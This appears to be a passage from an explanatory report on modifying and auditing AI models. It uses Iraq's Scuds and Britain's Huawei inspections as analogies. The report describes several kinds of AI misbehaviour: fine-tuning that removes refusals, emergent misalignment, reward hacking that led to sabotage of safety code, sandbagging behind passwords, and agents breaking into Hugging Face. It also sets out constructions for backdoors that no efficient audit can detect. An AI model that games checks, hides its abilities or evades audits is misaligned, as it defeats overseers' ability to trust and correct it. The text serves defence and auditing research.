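The distances are only rough guesses, but any reasonable ones move the centre of gravity a long way back.

The extra range also used up a margin of strength. Over short distances, a missile's greatest range is roughly *R* = *v*²/*g*, and the air pressure on it is ½ρ*v*², where *v* is its speed and ρ is the density of the air. The pressure at a given height is therefore about ½ρ*gR*, so a missile that flies twice as far meets about twice the pressure on the way down. The Iraqis had not redesigned the body for the higher pressure, and they had cut it open and rejoined it.

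Iraq fired more than 80 modified Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund, 1993) reports that essentially all of them broke up on re-entry. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that their higher speed, the shift in their centre of gravity, and re-entry at a large angle instead of nose first are possible causes, which may have acted together. The US Department of Defense adds the extra heating. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the missiles' tumbling to a lack of spin, but the original Scud B did not spin either.

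The break-up made an already inaccurate missile even less accurate, because the pieces fell unpredictably. It also reduced the energy of the impact. On the nominal figures in Sullivan's paper, an intact al-Hussein would have hit the ground with 2,700 megajoules of kinetic energy, compared with 1,100 from its explosive. A warhead that had separated from the missile's body and slowed down in the air would have hit with only 74 megajoules of kinetic energy.

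It is less clear that the Iraqis did this in ignorance. Any textbook on missiles explains the importance of the centre of gravity. Lewis and colleagues also note that in March 1988 the speaker of Iran's parliament publicly described Iraq's bad welding and said that the missiles could "do somersaults". Iraq then had almost three years to fix the problem. Its engineers may have been unable to, or may have decided that a missile that broke up over Tehran was better than one that could not reach it. About 2,000 people died in the attacks on Iranian cities in 1988, and Iran stopped its own missile attacks that April. In 1991 the break-up also helped Iraq by accident, because the debris and the warheads' spiralling made it harder for American Patriot missiles to intercept the warheads.

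Other engineers got more range from the Scud by changing more of it. The Scud C, a later version, is believed to carry 600 kg for 550 km and to have a warhead that separates from the body, according to CSIS's *R-11 (SS-1) “Scud”*. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Iran's Qiam carries 750 kg for more than 700 km and has a much lighter airframe and more compact guidance as well as longer tanks.

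### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning also looks like a local change. A bank that trains a model on its own letters expects it to write better letters and otherwise stay the same. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this expectation on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

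Some of the experiments were deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first had much the same effect. The most important result for an honest deployer is that ordinary training data also made models more harmful. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from about 5% to just over 30%, and Llama's from under 1% to about 16%.

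Training on harmless data doesn't protect a model's refusals because, as with backdoors, it doesn't measure the model's answers to prompts outside its examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a plausible reason why refusals are so easily lost. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. After starting a reply with "I cannot", a model will usually refuse, and after "Sure, here is", it tends to help. Fine-tuning on helpful answers changes the probabilities of those opening tokens.

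Training on some harmless examples weakens a model's safety much more than training on others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, selected 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in their effect on the weights. A Llama model trained on these complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% for a model trained on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. A deployer checking its training data for offensive content would have no reason to remove them.

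There are partial remedies. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the training data, which helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour. A method in the 2024 paper penalised changes to the first few tokens, which preserved most of the safeguards in its tests while the model still learned its new task. Both take little extra work, but a deployer will use them only if it knows the refusals are at risk.

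Only the developer can use a more durable method, which is to filter a whole field of science out of the model's original training data. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, but that this filtering makes a model harder to retrain for dangerous work. Filtering does not seem to give similar protection against toxic language or the loss of refusals. So a deployer whose model has stopped refusing questions about viruses needs to know how the developer made it safe. The lost refusals may matter little if the developer filtered out the knowledge, but they may have been the only protection in the weights if the developer only trained the model to refuse.

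The percentages above are for models from 2023, and a model from 2026 may do as badly or better. Developers have since learned a lot about safety training, but the fine-tuning loss still depends only on the new examples. Tse and colleagues still list the accidental removal of safeguards through harmless fine-tuning among the risks of frontier open-weight models.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to misbehave in ways unrelated to the training data. This is called emergent misalignment, and CrowdStrike suggested it as the reason for R1's insecure code. Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), before their work on the Terminator. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what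 it would do if it ruled the world or what a bored person might try.

On eight selected questions, about 20% of the modified GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The rate was that high partly because the researchers chose revealing questions. On a broader set that they had fixed in advance, it was about 6%. A modified version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 5% of the time.

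Two control experiments make the result more convincing. Training on secure code did not cause the problem, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. What the model learned therefore depended on both the code and the reason the conversation gave for writing it.

The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a deployer who repeated the test with 330 harmful requests after fine-tuning might conclude that the safeguards were intact and miss the misalignment.

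Other researchers found the same effect with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sport. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley's group reported rates of up to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, so the problem persisted in a more capable model.

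Turner and Soligo's group argued in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) that a model learns the general habit more easily than the narrow one, even when the examples contain only the narrow one. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported a compatible finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The bad training strengthened a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that normally accompanied the speech of villains and other unsavoury characters. Strengthening this pattern artificially made a healthy model misbehave, and suppressing it improved a misaligned one.

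OpenAI's group also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, follows from the experiment with the security class. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes it when the model is deployed. Because the model was instructed to give the bad answers, training on them is less likely to change its general character.

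Anthropic tested this under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Its model learned to cheat on programming tasks in environments used to train Claude, and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Inoculation prompting removed most of the broader misbehaviour even though the model still cheated. Anthropic said it had begun using the method for Claude, but that doesn't protect a company that fine-tunes another model on old code that nobody has checked for security flaws.

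### Repairs

Modifying a model can also improve it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Human experts identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and the company used these subjects to build a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered freely and reasoned as well as the original. The change is an improvement for a newspaper in Taipei, and Perplexity could make it without knowing why DeepSeek had censored the original.

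The repair was less robust than it looked. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller model from the same series and found little censorship at full precision. When they rounded its weights to lower precision, it started refusing questions again, and its refusals matched the party's views. A deployer should therefore test the version it will run, after compression and with the instructions it will use in service.

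It should also run every test on both the original model and the modified one, and test behavior that the repair was not meant to change. After a repair for censorship, that includes how the model responds to harmful requests and to open questions like Betley's, how secure its code is, and how it acts as an agent. Standard tests of ability are not enough. Hirundo's treated copy of Qwen3-Coder built working apps as often as the original, but it could still have lost some of its refusals.

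The number of prompts matters as well. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

so a model that passes all 330 of Qi's requests could still fail on nearly 1% of similar ones. If the original model failed on 0.1%, the repair could have made it nine times worse without the test showing it.

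With enough prompts, a deployer can find out fairly precisely what changed, but deciding whether a change is a fault is harder. A sum or a computer program can be checked against a correct answer. But suppose the original model refused to say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the repaired one gives a full answer. The deployer may have removed a needless refusal or a deliberate safeguard, and it cannot use the original to tell which, because the original's refusals are what it set out to change. The developer might know from its records why it trained the model to refuse. Without those records, the deployer has to write its own standard of correct behaviour, which will cover only the situations it thinks of.

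Where possible, a deployer may do better to leave the weights alone and put a filter around the model, since it can switch the filter off if adding it proves to be a mistake. A filter won't remove censorship, though, because it can't supply an answer that the model refuses to give. A deployer that does change the weights should at least keep the original file so that it can undo the change. The Iraqis could not have restored their original Scuds, because they had cut up three for every two al-Husseins they built.

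## What an audit of a model can and cannot establish

A deployer that cannot get a developer's records, or wants to check them, can examine the model itself or pay somebody else to do so. An audit is an examination by someone other than the developer, meant to support a stated claim about a system. The claim has to be fairly precise, because no evidence could settle whether a model is "safe". An auditor can work with a claim such as "This assistant obeys fewer than one in 1,000 of the instructions that attackers hide in emails". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes the auditor's job as weighing the available evidence against such a claim, within an agreed scope and by agreed criteria. Evidence can include test results, logs and documents.

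An audit is usually more specific than a benchmark and always weaker than a guarantee. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. It helps a buyer compare two models, but a hospital cannot learn from a score of 94% whether the failures in the other 6% would harm anyone. A guarantee covers every input, including those nobody has tried. Engineers can sometimes prove a guarantee for a small program, but nobody can yet do so for the general behaviour of a large language model.

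### Levels of access

What an auditor can claim depends first on what it gets to see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims this can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | How often the model does something on prompts like the ones tested | Its behaviour on other inputs, and the causes |
| Weights | Also read activations, retrain copies, and compare the file with another | What abilities further training brings out; whether and where two files differ | Why the weights came out as they did |
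| Training data | Search for poisoned documents or the source of a habit | Where a behaviour probably came from | Whether the developer handed over all the data |
| Developer's records | Read test results, code, logs and incident reports | What the developer did and knew | Whatever the developer never noticed or wrote down |

Auditors call the first level black-box access and the second white-box access. The meaning of "grey-box" is less settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for partial access to a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions without the weights. Readers of an audit report should therefore check what access the auditors had.

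Outside evaluators of closed frontier models mostly work through the developer's interface, and *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that they rarely, if ever, receive training data or model internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore examine it more closely than most evaluators can examine a closed one. Neither usually has access to what the last two rows of the table describe. Britain's inspectors of Huawei's telecoms equipment could at least read source code.

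After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms can support answers to the seven questions, but it is poor evidence about anything OpenAI did not want to discuss.

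How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the claim being checked. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the audited model they could see and how many queries they could make. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the model's internals in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. When the auditors tried to spot lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie they had not been trained on. The first two experiments used tiny models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier model. But a deployer that can't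 get the weights should at least ask for more queries.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time somebody calls it. The formula for the boiler's missing valve also gives the chance that *n* independent tests show the behaviour at least once:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cohere's figure for Qwen's attempted uploads is consistent with a chance per test, *p*, of at most about one in 100,000. At that rate, 10,000 tests have only a 9.5% chance of finding the behaviour, and a tester needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

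Running 300,000 short prompts is affordable, but running 300,000 software tasks would cost about $1.2 million at $3.99 each, the average cost of GLM-5.3 in the engineering test described earlier. The tester also has to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the tester will have to read through about 300 false alarms to find about three real cases.

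If *n* tests show no misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, by the rule applied earlier to Qi's 330 requests. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. That is a respectable result for a small office, but a company that makes a million calls to the model each week could still see up to 300 incidents in that time.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will get in service. It also assumes that the tests are independent, so sending the same prompt 10,000 times doesn't count as 10,000 tests. Good testers often break the first assumption on purpose by choosing prompts likely to cause trouble. They find more faults this way, but the bound then applies to the prompts they chose and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

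### Secret triggers

A backdoor breaks the same assumption in the attacker's favour. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of ten random letters, out of 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, possible strings. An auditor who tried a billion of them at random would have about one chance in 140,000 of finding the trigger, and ordinary test prompts would be even less likely to contain it. The bound of 3/*n* still holds for ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows the trigger can type it deliberately, and the chance of misbehaviour is then close to 1.

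Some triggers are ordinary phrases, like the year 2024 in the experiment by Hubinger's group. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a deployer cannot filter such a phrase out of users' messages without changing their meaning, and that standard test sets may not contain it. A tester who happened to think of varying the year would find the 2024 backdoor in minutes.

An audit that tests only one use of a model can also miss a backdoor that works in another. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) studied backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Three backdoored versions almost always gave the attacker's chosen answer when other software used their image features to classify pictures. When the same files were used to search for pictures matching a text, the attack's success rate fell to 0.0001.

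### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no efficient test, however clever, can detect a backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that decides on loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on past applications. But the company could design the program so that changing a few unimportant digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

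Their first construction uses a digital signature, the method by which computers check that a message is genuine. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The dishonest company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest program.
2. It adds a routine that treats part of each application as a message and the unimportant digits as a possible signature of it.
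3. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the honest decision. Otherwise it does nothing.

The bank would have to forge a digital signature to find even one application on which the altered program differs from the unaltered one. The method works for any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Further training may not help the bank either, because the company can also build the network so that ordinary training leaves it unchanged.

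The first result protects the backdoor from an auditor who can only send queries. One who has the weights might notice the signature-checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. Their second construction survives full access to the weights and even the training data, but covers far fewer models. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which makes its decision from the sign of

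Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where *x* is the input. The trainer draws the lists of numbers *g*ᵢ at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that it looks random, but *g*ᵢ · *k* is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term changes sign, and so does the decision. Telling these numbers from honestly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, on which designers of quantum-resistant encryption also rely. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers. A similar construction works for another one-layer network, under a different assumption.

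These theorems rule out an efficient detector that works for every kind of model, but they don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a model like Qwen. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the full-access proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a trained model's weights don't follow. The lattice backdoor also gives its owner less of an advantage than it seems to, because someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the owner's, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

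Bogdanov and colleagues have since extended the results to networks with many layers. Their backdoor is hard to detect even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer must be a fixed, random layer that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences very much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The backdoor lets its owner make the model treat two very different inputs as almost the same. An honest developer could use the same technique to prove that a model is its own work. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the approach to trained image classifiers.

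Hiding a backdoor in a language model is harder. Kalavasis and colleagues' construction works for some language models, but it relies on a technique for scrambling programs that is far too slow to use, and even the version of the model without a backdoor has to contain scrambled circuits. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic triggers into language models, so that no efficient search can set off the backdoor, even with access to the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), however, this does not fully hide the presence of a backdoor.

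All of these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data is in a weaker position. If training on labelled examples teaches a model the rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, consistent with this argument, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

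The argument is about working out the trigger rule from known examples, which an auditor of a suspect model normally doesn't have. It would be more useful after an incident, when a deployer has records of some inputs that set off the backdoor and wants to block the rest.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025, with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team limited to queries failed. This is encouraging for auditors with good access, but the evidence comes from one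 model and four teams, and it does not show how much the weights helped and how much the data did.

*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second AI model write many openings, without the usual chat format, for the model being tested to continue.

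Tools that read the model's activations were less effective than the best query tools. One of them, which pushed the model towards honesty, hindered the audit because the model confessed to faults it did not have and the agent wasted time on them. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been strongly trained not to confess. The average success rate on these models was 22%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

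This seems to conflict with the earlier game, in which access mattered so much, possibly because the agent never had the training data. The agent also ran on a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often misused its tools. The best query tools also require some control over the raw text that goes into the model, which someone who holds the weights always has but a customer using a developer's interface often lacks.

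Some of the models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and behaved normally with everybody else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary questioning. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The tool helped because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor who suspects that a model serves some customers worse could try the same method without having to guess which customers to ask about.

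Queries also work better on models that write out their reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and found that an auditing agent's success with queries had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. This kind of audit will probably get harder as frontier models learn to solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

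Neither Marks's game nor *AuditBench* could measure how often auditors wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden, because every model in them had something hidden. The UK AI Security Institute's game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include such models. It tested whether a team could spot models that hide their abilities in tests, which an auditor has to rule out before reporting that a model cannot do something dangerous. The auditors lost badly.

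The attackers prepared five models. Two had abilities that stayed hidden unless the prompt contained a kind of password, and three had no hidden abilities. One of the first two, Cedar, had learned to imitate a much smaller model so that its mistakes looked natural. The attackers also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly concluded that all three models without hidden abilities had them, and that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

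In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could also retrain the models. Showing Cedar a single correct worked answer made its scores jump, which revealed that it was guilty. But the auditors lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other guilty model and still accused two innocent ones, so they got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

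These results come from one team and five models. The attackers trained the deception in directly, which might make it harder to find than deception that arises by accident. The rules also stopped the auditors from working out which public models the five came from, a comparison a real deployer could often make. Still, the false alarms are worrying, because a deployer that rejects every model with odd habits will have none left to use, and one that learns to ignore odd habits may choose Cedar.

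### Scanners for backdoors

A scanner looks for signs that backdoors tend to leave, without knowing the trigger. Microsoft announced one for open-weight language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026), and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines how it works. Models tend to memorise the training examples that gave them a backdoor, so the scanner has the model generate text freely and looks for recurring fragments. It ranks these as possible triggers by how strongly they change the model's output and by the patterns around them in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones.

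The scanner doesn't need to retrain the model, so it takes little compute to run. On models trained to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of six cases. The tests covered models of 270 million to 14 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards. The method mainly finds fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee. AI News adds that the scanner needs the weights, so a customer of a closed model cannot use it, and that it detects backdoors but doesn't remove them.

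According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft claims a low rate of false alarms, but how low the rate needs to be depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored ones and about 2,000 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine. The scanner would still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

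The scanner also relies on the model revealing its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 pieces of free writing related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked that piece second, but the pieces ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor who got this far would have a hint about the subject but would still have to find the trigger.

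A deployer may not need to know the trigger if it can detect the misbehaviour as it begins. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple detectors trained on activations could predict when one of the sleeper-agent models was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one normal case, they scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. A deployer could run such a detector continuously, but an attacker who knew about it might train the model to evade it.

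### Comparing a model with a clean copy

An auditor's task changes a great deal if it has a copy of the model from before anyone could have tampered with it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how much, using a small model called Phi-2. In less than six minutes, Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights (about 0.0002%) so that a trigger made it print a particular word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's preferred next token matched the original's at every position tested.

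An auditor checking only those answers would have passed the model. But when Tanveer subtracted the original weights from the altered ones, the change was obvious. His method flags any row of weights whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average, and the most altered row was 226 standard deviations above it. The attacker had kept the model's ordinary behaviour the same by changing very few weights, which made those few stand out.

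Without a clean copy, Tanveer had to look for suspicious tokens and see what the model wrote after them. He ran this version of his scanner on 22 models, five with backdoors and 17 without. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" and cleared none. Every "backdoored" label in this set was right, but an auditor could learn very little from a "suspicious" one. These figures may overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer had adjusted its rules while looking at some of the same models.

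Comparing a model with a clean copy shows whether and where somebody changed it, but not why. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on data that planted a backdoor and another on harmless data. The comparison flagged both. Their largest deviations were 14.6 and 14.1, and the changes touched the same number of weight tables, so these measures could not distinguish the backdoored copy from the harmless one. A bank that compares a downloaded fine-tuned model with its base will nearly always find large differences, and then has to find out what they do. Direct comparison is most useful when the file is supposed to be identical to the clean copy, or nearly so. If it should be identical, checking it against a published fingerprint takes less work, provided that the fingerprint comes from a source the attacker doesn't control.

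If the deployer suspects the developer itself, there is usually no clean copy to compare the model with. Whatever made Qwen3.8 use an address in Beijing was presumably already in the weights when Alibaba released them, so comparing a download with the official file would show only that the two match.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that work even against undetectable backdoors, and compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Suppose a program adds two numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of pairs. To find *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program work out *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. Each step uses a pair that looks random,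 so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and the most common answer over many repeats is almost certainly correct. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular pair would gain nothing, because the user never asks about that pair directly.

The method depends on the correct answers having a simple mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for answers close to certain functions, such as a linear function or a polynomial. A deployer whose model writes letters or reviews contracts cannot use it, because nobody knows how to split a request for a letter into random requests and add up the replies.

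The 2022 paper considered other defences. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the results, which defeats a backdoor that depends on very small changes, but only if the bank knows roughly how small they are. Alternatively, the trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer helped to choose. Such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and it does not help someone who downloads a finished model.

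Rougher methods exist for language models. In the British game, both models that had been hiding their ability on a test task regained all of it after further training on one correct worked answer. The same training sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely do this training before they measure what a model can do.

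Tanveer also found that rounding the weights to 4-bit numbers, which many deployers do anyway to save memory, stopped the planted output in all three models where it had worked. But an attacker who expects deployers to round the weights could train the backdoor to survive rounding. Rounding can also bring back a fault, as it did with the censorship in one of the repaired DeepSeek models.

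## Auditing and vetting in practice: Huawei equipment and open-weight models

Most research on auditing AI models is only a few years old, but Britain spent more than a decade inspecting foreign equipment it already relied on, and it published the results. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had supplied British operators since the 2000s. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government.

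Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the government's cyber security agency, now called the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), directed its work. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, reported every year to the National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young also checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre, and found no major concerns.

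### What the inspectors could see

The inspectors had much better access than almost anyone who deploys an AI model. They could read Huawei's source code, build working copies of British operators' networks and talk to Huawei's engineers about problems. The centre had about 40 staff and evaluated 27 products in 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), and 39 in 2018.

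British officials could also check whether Huawei did what it said. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes a meeting in Shanghai at which Huawei presented its process for tracking other companies' software in its products. The NCSC then picked one common component, the encryption library OpenSSL, and asked for searches of the live development database. The searches showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known security holes. A company reading an AI developer's safety report can't run a check like this.

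### Matching the code to the equipment

An inspector learns little about a product from reading source code unless the product was built from that code. The centre therefore tried to establish what it called binary equivalence. Its staff would compile the source code themselves and show that the result matched the binary code Huawei had shipped, apart from differences they could explain.

They first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) attributes the failure to a team at Huawei's headquarters, which had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. The centre's inspectors seem to have been reading an incomplete copy until 2017.

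Even the full source code did not produce matching binaries, because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. A build's result depends on the source code, the compiler, its settings and whatever else is on the machine. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could turn the same source into different binaries. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. After much work by both sides, one of four pilot products could be built repeatably, but no British operator could install that version.

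By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The Board was still not satisfied, because Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, whereas a well-run software company gets repeatable builds from its normal work. The Board had also pointed out that a match doesn't show whether the code is any good.

### The defects they found

Much of the code was bad. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station, the second of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The first contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. The second had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known security holes, some dating from 2006.

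The centre also looked at how the software handled memory. When a program receives a message, it copies the message into a reserved space. If the message is too long and nothing checks its length, the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control. Safer copying functions take the size of the space as an extra input and do not copy more than fits. Huawei's own rules required the safer functions, but on a circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions used the unsafe versions. For functions that copy text, the figure was 22%.

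Some of the code only looked safe. In one place, programmers defined a function with "safe" in its name that discarded the size of the available space and called the ordinary unsafe function, which could easily have misled someone reading the source code. In another, they gave the length of the message as the size of the available space, so the check compared a number with itself and always passed. A count of function names in the binary would have recorded that call as safe. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. The developers may simply have wanted to satisfy a rule without rewriting old code.

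The inspectors also found many careless conversions between number formats, the kind of mistake that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. Many products used an old operating system whose supplier was about to end normal support. In that system, one compromised program could expose all the others.

The NCSC believed that these defects came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, and warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. Poor engineering is the most plausible explanation for the 70 copies of OpenSSL, though a flaw could still have been planted among the ordinary ones.

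### What "limited assurance" meant

In 2018 the Board told the National Security Adviser that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently dealt with the risks from Huawei equipment. The Board was judging how much the evidence supported, and it gave no percentage. At first its two main reasons were that inspectors could not trace the code they read to the equipment in use, and that some of the software would soon lose its supplier's support. A year later the Board put more weight on Huawei's poor engineering and the lack of a credible plan to improve it.

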